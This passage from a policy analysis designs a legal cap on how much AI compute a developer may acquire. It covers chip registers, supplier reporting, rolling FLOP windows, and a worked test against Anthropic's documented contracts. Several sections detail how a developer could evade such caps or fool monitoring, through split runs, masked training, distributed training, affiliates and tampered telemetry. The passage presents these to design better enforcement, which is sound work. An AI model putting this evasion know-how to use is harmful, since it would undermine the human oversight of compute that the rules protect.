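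Nvidia already has a version of this technology. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The system monitors more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays to judge where they are (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Even if all of those were B300s, they would make up under 2% of the compute sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain how audits would verify location (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). The software can cryptographically confirm the identity of Blackwell and newer chips but not of the H100 generation, which is older and so more likely to be resold.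 An earlier prototype did work on H100s, so Nvidia may be able to close this gap.

Audits of cloud providers are the only check in the table that covers use, so they are the most relevant to a domestic cap. They rely on billing and allocation records. One provider's records don't show what a customer rents from others, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share information, as banks do about fraud.

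Even a thorough inspection covers only the sites the inspector knows about. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose routine inspections missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the early 1990s. The agency later began to assess a country's nuclear activity as a whole. A compute regulator could likewise compare chip inventories with electricity use, imports and suppliers' reports.

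BIS would struggle to do all this itself. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the agency in fiscal 2027, which would double the staff who work on export controls, according to Gerut. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this budget would be too small and suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet.

### Chip-location bills in Congress

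The Chip Security Act would require some form of checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not been enacted by December 4.

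The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The House committee's version lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits and location checks. It does not require companies to build in tracking or remote shutoff, and it lets the department waive some requirements that would harm US competitiveness, ZDNet Korea reports. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about chip diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

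The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia staff had told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its Fleet Intelligence requirement has since made it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. It is still fair to call tracking untested, since nobody has shown that the system catches determined smugglers.

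Other critics find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, and that a year is too long to wait. Rehman is right about the audits, because the replicas in the Supermicro case show what a company can do with time to prepare. If the Commerce Department accepted announced audits alone, the law would add little.

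The defense bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Separately, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, but it still needed a House vote. It would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information helps BIS collect, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers could be especially useful against sublets, because employees know who uses a cluster even when the chips have not moved.

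None of these bills would require reports of chip sales between companies inside the United States, so a domestic cap would need its own rules on resale.

### Drafting rules for resale

A regulator could start by requiring reports of transfers. CNAS proposed that BIS require notice of exports, reexports and changes of ownership. A cap should define transfers more broadly, to include long leases and sales of companies that own chips, since both can change who controls the chips without changing their legal owner. The definition should also include seizures by lenders after a default. Many neoclouds borrow against their hardware, so one bankruptcy could put tens of thousands of chips on the market at once.

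The buyer and seller should both report a chip sale, so that the regulator can spot sales only one of them has reported. If a purchase would take a developer over its limit, they should report it before the sale so the regulator can stop it. Small sales could be exempt, as long as the law adds together all sales between the same parties over a year.

A register would record each chip's serial number, model, owner, operator and location. It has to include chips already in use. If it started with new sales, the regulator would not know about the 30,000 H100s in the opening example until someone reported selling them, and a seller who didn't report would run little risk of being caught. Owners could declare their existing chips once, and the regulator could compare the declarations with manufacturers' past sales. The register would need the same confidentiality as suppliers' customer reports,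 since it would show each developer's capacity. Rules for foreign sites would be harder to enforce. Avellar and Grunewald note that covering re-exports depends on cooperation from foreign companies and governments.

The law must also specify how long the first seller stays responsible. Under US export rules, Nvidia and server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Sellers have to investigate warning signs, but the standard gives them little reason to look for more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on December 1, 2026, that the company had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them. According to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, said that Nvidia's export control executives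 had admitted in 2025 that they had not read news reports about smuggling tactics. Allen's account is one side of a private conversation, but the behavior he describes is compatible with a knowledge standard.

The first seller of a chip should stay responsible for its paperwork until the register shows a new owner. The seller would have to put the reporting duty into its sales contract, require buyers to pass it on when they resell, and tell the regulator about any chip that turns up somewhere unexpected, for instance in a request for repairs. It would be liable for failing to do these things, and each later owner would be liable for its own transfers. Making Nvidia liable for every later misuse would go too far, because it cannot control a chip that has passed through three owners and would probably respond by refusing to sell to small customers.

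A cap needs a rule for lost and scrapped chips because an owner can easily use them to explain a shortfall. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, such chips stopped counting. A cap should instead keep counting a chip toward its last registered owner until a recycler or the manufacturer confirms its serial number. For a stolen chip, the owner would need a police report. Failure rates can help regulators spot suspicious claims. At 0.45% a year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450, so an owner that wrote off 5,000 in a year should expect an inspection. But that rate comes from about five failures a year in one small fleet, so a regulator should collect figures from large operators before using any number as a trigger.

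## Short rentals and orders split across suppliers

A chip register records sales, but an owner can rent the same chip to a different customer every month. Suppose a developer rents 2,000 H100s for 30 days, then 2,000 from another supplier for the next 30, and so on for a year. Whether the developer exceeds a limit depends on how the law measures its use and over what period.

### Turning a rental into FLOP

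Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for the amount of computation a customer has used:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilization × seconds of use

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilization, the first month's rental comes to 2,000 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

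Under a law that allowed 10²⁵ FLOP in any month, this rental would use about a fifth of the developer's allowance. Twelve such rentals in a row would total about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP without exceeding the limit. If the developer used its whole allowance every month, it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

The law has to specify which peak speed to use. At the H100's 8-bit speed, the same rental would count as 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization. With the chip's 16-bit peak, the formula gives about 38,000. One regulator's compute total for a fleet could therefore be more than 50% higher than another's if they used different assumptions.

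Utilization is harder to determine because some suppliers do not measure it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest applying a default figure to the chip-hours on the customer's bill, or estimating utilization from power use. The power estimate is rough, since power use does not rise in proportion to the work done. A fixed default of 40% would turn a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP into a limit of about 7 million H100-hours, which anyone can check against invoices. A developer that achieved 60% would get 50% more computation from the same allowance, but that seems acceptable if it avoids arguments about every customer's efficiency.

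### How the measuring period decides what escapes

The table compares four limits on three patterns of rental, all at 40% utilization. The burst uses 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rental across two months uses 1.8 × 10²⁵.

| Limit | 2,000 H100s for twelve 30-day periods in a row | 18,000 H100s from June 16 to July 15 | 16,000 H100s for five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s at any moment | Allowed | Over | Over |
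| 10²⁵ FLOP in a calendar month | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in any 30 days | Allowed | Over | Allowed |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in any 12 months | Over, during the fifth rental | Over | Allowed |

A calendar-month limit works worst because the allowance resets on a known date. The rental that runs from mid-June to mid-July uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in each month, so it stays under the limit in both months but uses almost twice that limit in 30 days. The AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception had the same weakness because it renewed each January, so a customer could have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 a few weeks later.

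A rolling total has no reset date. On any day, the regulator adds up the previous 30 days or 12 months, so moving a rental by a week does not help the developer. The window still has to be long enough, because a 30-day window misses the year of small rentals just as a calendar month does.

The right window length depends on how long a developer would be willing to spread out its work. A large training run typically takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist (2026) assume in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that no developer would accept more than about 18 months. With a 12-month window, a developer could use its full allowance at the start of an 18-month project and again a year later, which an 18-month window would prevent.

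A limit on how many chips a customer can use at once is easier to enforce than a limit on total computation, because the supplier knows how many chips it is about to provide and can refuse an order before service starts. Total computation is known for certain only once the work is done. But a limit on chips also blocks short rentals of many chips that use little computation in total, such as the five-day rental in the table.

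A limit on total computation is a useful backstop only if it is lower than the total the capacity limit already allows. A developer that kept 100,000 H100s busy at 40% utilization would perform about 1.25 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so an annual limit of that size would add nothing to a capacity limit of 100,000 H100s. An annual limit of 6 × 10²⁶ would let the developer run all its chips at that utilization for about half the year, or half of them for the whole year.

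### The market for short rentals

Cloud customers mainly either rent compute on demand, paying by the second or the hour, or reserve machines for days or months, according to Heim and colleagues. A limit that ignored contracts shorter than 30 days would therefore exempt an ordinary part of the market. A developer could also keep chips for 364 days by signing thirteen 28-day contracts in a row.

At the one-year contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour, 2,000 H100s cost about $3.4 million for 30 days and $41 million for a year, though short contracts may cost more. Reaching 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $165 million. A frontier developer could afford that, even at double the hourly rate.

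Supply probably constrains large short rentals more than price does. A company that kept 30,000 H100s free for short bookings would lose about $1.7 million in revenue each day they sat idle, and neoclouds that have borrowed to buy chips need long contracts to satisfy their lenders. Large short rentals are therefore more likely to come from companies with surplus capacity to sublet, or from contracts that keep renewing. A capacity limit covers all of these rentals, and it should count reserved chips from the day they become available, even if the customer leaves them idle.

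### Would splitting a run take more than ten suppliers?

Avoiding a limit through short rentals is a matter of timing. Compute structuring is a broader problem in which a developer divides or alters its work so that each part stays below a threshold. Seferis and Fist describe three forms:

- **Sequential splitting.** One supplier's chips train a model partway, and another supplier's chips continue from the saved copy.
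- **Parallel splitting.** Several suppliers' chips train copies of the same model at the same time, each on part of the data, and regularly exchange updates.
- **Masking.** The developer makes training look like something else, such as answering users' queries or forecasting the weather.

Most research on structuring concerns thresholds for a single training run, like the 10²⁶ operations in the revoked 2023 executive order. To enforce one, a regulator has to determine which jobs belong to the same run. A regulator enforcing a cap on total compute can skip that step, because the cap covers everything a developer uses. Relatedly, Heim and colleagues note that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on the size of any one job.

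In 2024, Heim and colleagues argued that a well-placed threshold would make splitting orders across suppliers impractical. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten suppliers to train the next one while keeping each order below the threshold. Finding that many with enough capacity would be "a formidable challenge", and doing so undetected would be harder still. If training compute kept growing tenfold, the generation after that would need more than a hundred suppliers.

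The arithmetic is correct, but the argument is weaker for 2026. With a threshold of 10²⁶, each of ten suppliers would have to provide about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. The largest cloud companies are no longer the only ones that can offer capacity on this scale, since Anthropic's 2026 commitments to just two neoclouds would pay for about 780,000 H100s for five years. A supplier would still notice an order for 32,500 H100s. The argument's main strength is that each order would be worth more than $160 million, so a rule on reporting large customers would cover it.

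As training methods improve, a developer also needs fewer suppliers to stay under the threshold. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years, and two suppliers would then be enough. A fixed threshold therefore becomes easier to avoid for any given capability, though harder for the largest new models.

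### Training across distant sites

Parallel splitting used to slow training severely. In ordinary training, the copies of the model exchange updates after every step, which involves so much data that the chips need a specialized network inside one building. Chips belonging to ten companies in ten places would have spent most of their time waiting for updates.

New algorithms reduce this communication by letting the copies work independently for longer between exchanges. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that communication can be cut by up to about 500 times. The startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research trained models of about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on chips on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. In one of these runs, INTELLECT-1, the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.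 At two bytes per parameter, each exchange is 20 gigabytes, which averages 70 megabits a second over the 38 minutes, a rate many home connections can carry.

These models did worse on tests than others of their size, and it was unclear how much of the gap better methods could close. They were also far smaller than frontier models. Large companies, by contrast, train across sites because no single location can easily supply enough power. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, though neither company has published the distances between them.

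Kryś and colleagues conclude that parallel splitting has become significantly more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Their conclusion weakens the part of the 2024 argument about performance. It does not affect the part about quantity, because the new algorithms change where the chips can be, not how many a developer needs. A cap on total compute is therefore much less vulnerable to these algorithms than a rule based on detecting one large cluster. The remote access rule's test for linked data centers is more vulnerable, since a customer might train across sites that do not share a fast network.

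*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) is a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It finds that new algorithms for distributed training could let developers train frontier-scale models on scattered hardware, arranged to escape rules on registering and monitoring clusters. It recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, using forensic accounting to trace money, and setting thresholds for clusters by memory as well as computing speed.

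MIRI had earlier proposed a low speed threshold in its draft international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be registered, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A developer that wanted to hide 100,000 H100s in unregistered clusters would have to run 6,250 of them.

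A memory threshold can cover clusters that a speed threshold misses. In parallel splitting, each site normally holds a full copy of the model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. But a cluster of slower chips with more memory could hold the model while staying under the speed threshold. A rule that requires registration when a cluster exceeds either threshold would cover it.

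A registration threshold of 16 chips suits a worldwide halt but would be too strict for a domestic cap. Sixteen H100s in new servers cost about $800,000, so many universities and ordinary companies would have to register. For a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, registering only sites above 1,000 would exempt most of them, and a developer would still need at least 100 sites to keep that much compute unregistered.

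### How suppliers could detect splitting

Seferis and Fist set out the most detailed method for detecting structuring, using records that cloud suppliers mostly already have. They draw on Heim and colleagues, who studied suppliers' privacy policies and interviewed staff at six suppliers about what information the companies collect.

| Record | Who holds it now | How easily a customer can falsify it |
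|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Every supplier | Fairly easily |
| Chips ordered and hours used | Every supplier, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines, traffic in and out | Suppliers, for maintenance | Possible, with a loss of efficiency |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some suppliers | Possible, with a loss of efficiency |
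| The customer's code and data | No supplier, by design | Suppliers would need new tools to check this privately |

The method has two stages. The supplier first sorts individual jobs, and then someone looks for combinations.

1. If the customer declares that a job is training, the supplier accepts that.
2. Otherwise, the supplier compares the job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the network between machines. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and a job that reaches one or two counts as potential training.
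3. For each customer, the system adds up possible training jobs that ran one after another. It marks the customer for inspection if their combined total or average speed is too high.
4. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. It repeats the check for mixtures of sequential and parallel jobs.

If the legal limit is 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for a single job, so that a developer could not avoid detection by dividing a run into a few dozen jobs. They also want the speed threshold low enough that a customer below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model, by which time they expect the rest of the industry to have advanced.

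The speed test makes the method useful against short rentals. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years takes a little over 10¹⁸ a second, the peak speed of about 1,070 H100s. The developer that rents 2,000 H100s every month would exceed that speed on the first day, long before its running total became suspicious. Heim and colleagues recommend that suppliers record both speed and total for the same reason.

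The low speed threshold would also flag many customers that don't train models. Renting 1,070 H100s costs about $22 million a year, and a company could easily spend that on answering users' queries. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect only a handful of suppliers and customers to operate on this scale. That was more plausible before neoclouds grew so quickly, and the number of inspections could now be large.

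### How well the detection method holds up

Seferis and Fist argue, without having run experiments, that the method handles masking, sequential splitting and parallel splitting, with one exception.

They argue that a customer can mask a job by adding fake activity but cannot remove the computation, speed and bandwidth that training needs. A job that exceeds the thresholds will therefore still exceed them when masked. This works if the thresholds are low enough to include every way of training a frontier model. A customer can also use a less efficient training method that needs less bandwidth, but the job would still reach the computation and speed thresholds and count as potential training.

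Sequential splitting is the easiest case to handle, because the combined speed is the same whether one supplier or ten do the work. However, someone has to add up the speeds of all ten.

Whether parallel splitting avoids detection depends on how much data the sites exchange. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and training takes 100,000 updates. A site that sent the full model after every update would send 200,000 terabytes. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the data threshold a few orders of magnitude below the full amount, which in this case might be 200 terabytes. If an algorithm reduced communication 500-fold, the site would still send 400 terabytes, and the system would flag it. A 2,000-fold reduction would reduce the traffic to 100 terabytes, below the threshold.

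The exception is therefore training that needs almost no communication. A developer might train parts of a model separately and combine them at the end, which researchers have done with small models. Seferis and Fist doubted that this would scale, partly because the experiments they knew of involved models of at most a billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues describe models ten times larger, with 10 billion parameters, so that reason for doubt is getting weaker. If such training worked for frontier models, Seferis and Fist expect that regulators might need chips that can prove what they have computed.

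A limit on a developer's total compute would work better in that case, because it does not use the data test. The compute for ten separately trained parts would all count toward the developer's total.

Seferis and Fist's second stage checks one customer at a time, which leaves another gap. If fifty apparently unrelated companies each rented 1,000 H100s, none would reach the speed threshold, yet together they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The defense is to also compare traffic between different customers' machines, and to count companies that work for the same developer together under the aggregation rule. Seferis and Fist assume know-your-customer checks, but those rely on identity records, which are the records customers can most easily falsify.

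*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the defense against structuring "collapses" if customers can disguise training well enough to fool each supplier, because the suppliers then have no suspicious activity to combine. The paper's detection method uses readings that chips already report. Training repeatedly corrects the model with a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass that produces an answer and so uses more energy. A company that runs its own chips could tamper with the readings, so the paper calls for protection built into the hardware.

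Classifiers still make errors when sorting jobs by type. In research that Heim and colleagues cite, they reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten kinds of model. A classifier with a 5% error rate would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 honest jobs. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a government, and that results from standardized tests may not carry over to real customers. A cap on total compute requires classifying jobs only where it has exceptions for particular uses, which is another reason to have few exceptions.

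Splitting is less effective against random inspections of chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers a system in which chips periodically save a snapshot of what they are computing and an inspector later examines a sample of the chips. The paper proves that spreading a run over more chips for less time cannot lower the chance of detection, because the total number of snapshots stays the same and more chips hold evidence. If an inspector samples 1,000 chips from a million, and each chip in the run has saved a snapshot, the chance of finding at least one chip from the run is 63% when the run used 1,000 chips and over 99.9% when it used 10,000. But suppliers do not run such a system today, and it would require access to chips worldwide.

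A 2025 game-theoretic study by RAND, an American research organization, reached a less optimistic conclusion than Seferis and Fist and found significant gaps in some monitoring schemes. The two conclusions are compatible because the methods differ. Seferis and Fist list the known tactics and ask whether a well-informed monitor would notice each one, while game theory treats the monitor and the developer as opponents who each choose a strategy in response to the other's. For example, a developer can use a published threshold to decide how large each piece can be, and a published inspection schedule to know when to be ready. Seferis and Fist's result therefore suggests that suppliers could detect structuring if they kept good records and combined them, which they do not yet do across the industry.

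### Pooling suppliers' records

A supplier can fairly easily detect an order split across its own data centers, because it can see all of them. It can't see what its customers rent elsewhere, so someone has to combine the suppliers' records.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that each supplier total a customer's jobs, check the result against the chip-hours it billed, and report twice a year. They would limit this to customers above a certain number of chip-hours in a quarter. Reporting twice a year is too slow for a cap, since a typical 100-day training run could begin and end between two reports. For a capacity limit, suppliers should report a large rental before it starts and whenever it grows or ends, and report total chip-hours each month as a check. The rental reports should give start and end dates, because a monthly total cannot show whether two rentals overlapped.

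To combine their records, suppliers could exchange them directly, send them to a neutral clearinghouse that their industry pays for, or report them to the regulator. Seferis and Fist prefer a central regulator but think suppliers might share information voluntarily before one exists.

Direct exchange has the worst competition problems. Google and Microsoft both rent out compute and develop their own AI models, so a shared database would show them how much capacity their rivals had reserved and when. It would also show each supplier what its competitors were selling to the same customers, which could help suppliers coordinate prices or divide up the market. Heim and colleagues list these antitrust implications among the problems any exchange would have to solve.

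Giving each customer a code instead of a name, as Seferis and Fist suggest, would protect small companies more than large ones. Only a few developers use several hundred thousand chips, so anyone in the industry could guess which developer had a code linked to that much compute. Hiding names is not enough, because the amounts themselves are sensitive.

A better arrangement would let suppliers send in records without seeing the customer's combined total. Before starting a large rental, a supplier would ask the regulator or clearinghouse whether the order would take the customer over its limit, and would receive only a yes or no. Repeated questions could still reveal how much of the limit is left. If the limit were 100,000 chips and a supplier could ask about made-up orders, ten well-chosen questions would show the customer's remaining allowance to within about 100 chips. The system should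 therefore accept questions only about orders the customer has signed, and log each question so that the customer can see who asked.

A clearinghouse run by the suppliers would cost the government less, but the largest suppliers would probably fund and govern it. For a domestic cap, the regulator is better placed to hold each developer's totals, since it needs them anyway to decide whether a developer has broken the law. It would have to protect the totals from release under public-records requests and limit which staff could see them. It could publish industry-wide totals if each figure covered enough developers to conceal any one of them.

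Some suppliers will be abroad, where privacy and confidentiality laws may restrict what they can send to an American agency. Europe's top court has twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. For allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that suppliers report foreign customers to the customer's own government, which could then share some of the information. Under a domestic cap, the customer is an American developer, so the law could require it to authorize every supplier to report its use. Reports of company names and chip counts would also contain little personal data.

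Pooling cannot verify compute that a developer owns, because the supplier and the customer are then the same company. Google, for example, could leave some of its own chips out of its report without contradicting any invoice. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such companies. Close partnerships need some of the same scrutiny, because a supplier that has invested in a developer also gains when the developer grows faster than the cap allows.

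## Testing a complete design on a frontier AI developer

Anthropic's contracts are a useful test for a draft limit because they are unusually well documented in the prospectus the company published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The contracts are ordinary and lawful, but they use most of the channels that a limit on major cloud providers would leave open.

### How a frontier developer buys compute

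The amounts in this table come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Some are minimums and others are maximums, so they are only a rough guide to the size of each deal.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount and term | Would a limit on renting from major cloud providers cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing on Google's TPU chips | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | Yes |
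| Amazon | Cloud computing, including Trainium chips | At least $110 billion, to 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing on Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | Yes |
| Google and other TPU providers | More TPU capacity, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Partly |
| Broadcom | Leases of TPU equipment | About $161.2 billion, five-year leases | No |
| xAI, SpaceX's AI arm | Nvidia chips in a rival's data centers | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | No |
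| Nscale | Nvidia chips from a neocloud | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | No |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips from a neocloud | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | No |
| AMD | Hardware from a chipmaker | More than $20 billion | No |

The three cloud contracts with major providers add up to about $269 billion, a third of the total. Deals worth about $388 billion, nearly half, would fall outside the limit.

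The largest item is the lease from Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on TPUs. These chips do not reach the developer through Google's cloud, though a drafter might assume they do. The covered share will probably shrink further. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic told investors it was moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and chips it leases directly.

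Anthropic leases compute from xAI, a direct competitor. *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the part of the lease at xAI's Colossus 1 site covers more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. Even if every chip were only an H100, that would be more than twice the 100,000 H100-equivalents used as an example limit in earlier sections. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), gave the price in May as $1.25 billion a month. By October the price at full delivery was about $3.1 billion a month. A rule that checked the contract only at signing would have missed that growth.

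Nscale will supply Anthropic with about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. At the average power use of OpenAI's fleet in 2025, that would run about 420,000 H100-equivalents, and newer chips should do more computing with the same power. Microsoft is taking 1.35 gigawatts at the same campus (Kobie, 2026, in *Reports*). If Microsoft rented some of that to Anthropic, Anthropic would be using the campus through two contracts, and only the one with Microsoft would count toward the limit.

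A list of suppliers in the law would also go out of date quickly. In August, Anthropic signed a $10 billion contract for computing capacity in Norway with Volta Infra Holdings, a company formed only that January, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*.

In September, Akamai, best known for delivering web content, announced that Anthropic had committed to spend $11.6 billion with it over seven years for work that runs on CPUs, the general-purpose chips found in ordinary computers. A limit measured in H100-equivalents would not count these chips. That is mostly the right result, because CPUs do little of the arithmetic in training, and counting them would extend the limit to every large web host. A cautious drafter could still require reports of very large CPU contracts.

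The same deal gives Anthropic the right to buy shares equal to about 5% of Akamai, and more than half of that right depends on further purchases. Amazon holds roughly 9% of Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Neither stake reaches the 25% at which the model aggregation rule presumes control, so the rule would not combine these companies' totals.

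Anthropic also buys short-term compute, at a higher unit price, when demand exceeds its capacity. This compute is scarce. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a broker whose staff travel the world looking for spare chips and found some in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop. Such finds help startups more than a frontier developer, which would need hundreds of them.

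Even this prospectus is incomplete. It gives no chip counts or power figures, and it mentions deals without describing them. Tom's Hardware's list of the named deals does not include Akamai, Volta or a reported $50 billion arrangement with the cloud provider Fluidstack.

### Adding one clause at a time

Suppose a fictional developer, Larch, faces this limit: "No developer may rent more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at any one time from the major cloud providers combined, on contracts of 30 days or more." The word "combined" matters, because without it Larch could rent 100,000 from each provider. Larch has five sources of compute:

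- 100,000 H100-equivalents from major providers
- 30,000 from neoclouds
- 20,000 leased from a rival developer
- 10,000 in second-hand chips that it owns
- 15,000 in reservations shorter than 30 days

The total is 175,000, and Larch complies with the law. The extra 75,000 would cost about $1.5 billion a year at the August 2026 price of an H100. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the first half of 2026, so the price would not deter a company of that size.

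| Clause added | Larch's counted total | Main cost | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | Reports from a few very large companies | 75,000 |
| 1. Count every company whose business is renting out compute | 130,000 | Neoclouds report their large customers | 45,000: the rival's lease, the used chips and the short reservations |
| 2. Count all rented or leased compute, whoever provides it | 150,000 | Companies that rent out spare chips as a sideline must report too | 25,000: the used chips and the short reservations |
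| 3. Count chips the developer owns | 160,000 | A register of new and existing chips | 15,000: the short reservations |
| 4. Remove the 30-day minimum | 175,000 | Suppliers report large rentals before they start | Compute that Larch moves to another company |
| 5. Count affiliates and contractors that work for the developer | 175,000 | Rulings on who controls whom | Compute that Larch leaves out of its report |
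| 6. Check the developer's total against reports from suppliers and chip sellers | 175,000 | Staff, secure records and inspections | Compute that nobody reports, and answers that Larch buys from a rival's models |

The first two clauses bring in 50,000 of the missing 75,000 and require some extra reports. The third brings in only 10,000 and needs a register covering every large owner of chips. A legislature should still include it, because once the other channels closed, Larch would have a strong reason to buy more used chips. Resales of even 1% of existing chips a year would more than replace everything the other clauses had taken away. The register can come later than the other clauses, but from the start the law should at least count the chips that Larch reports owning.

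The fifth clause adds nothing to the total in the table because Larch has not yet tried to get around the first four. If it moved 75,000 H100-equivalents to a contractor that trained models only for Larch, Larch's total under the first four clauses would fall to 100,000, and the fifth would bring it back to 175,000.

The regulator would probably have little paperwork. BIS expects the remote access rule, which covers data centers across the world, to bring about a hundred more license applications a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A cap on a handful of developers should produce fewer. The regulator would spend most of its effort checking developers' compute totals.

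Even with all six clauses in place, Larch's engineers could pay to use a rival's best model for their research. The computation would run on the rival's chips and count toward the rival's cap. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) raises a similar problem for rules that delay a company's use of its own newest models. Counting the computation behind every purchased answer would be hard, and the rival's cap already limits how much computation it can sell, so reports of large purchases are probably enough.

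The example uses small numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 17 times the example's limit of 100,000, so a real limit that low would force every leading developer to give up most of its compute.

### Contracts that already exist

Larch must now give up 75,000 H100-equivalents, and the law has to allow for the contracts it has signed. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion in Anthropic's earlier prospectus was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The main exception was the xAI agreements, which either side could end on 90 days' notice. A developer with similar contracts would keep the capacity it had to pay for anyway and drop the contracts it could cancel. A sudden cap could therefore shift business to the largest cloud companies, which have the strictest contracts, and away from their rivals and short-term sellers.

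Exempting every contract signed before the law would avoid that, but for Anthropic it would leave hundreds of billions of dollars of compute outside the limit. It would also give every developer a reason to sign contracts for as much compute as possible before the law took effect, as Chinese companies seem to have done before the remote access rule.

A better transition would count capacity from the day a supplier delivers it. Much of what Anthropic has ordered has not arrived. Nscale's chips should come online in late 2027, and AMD's first delivery is due that year. The law could hold each developer at its current size for a year before any reduction, and let it sublet capacity it cannot use.

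### Limiting what developers do with compute

An acquisition cap limits all of a developer's work, including answering customers' questions. A legislature mainly worried about rapid gains in AI abilities could instead limit the research that produces them, without capping the developer's total compute. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published several proposals of this kind in 2026.

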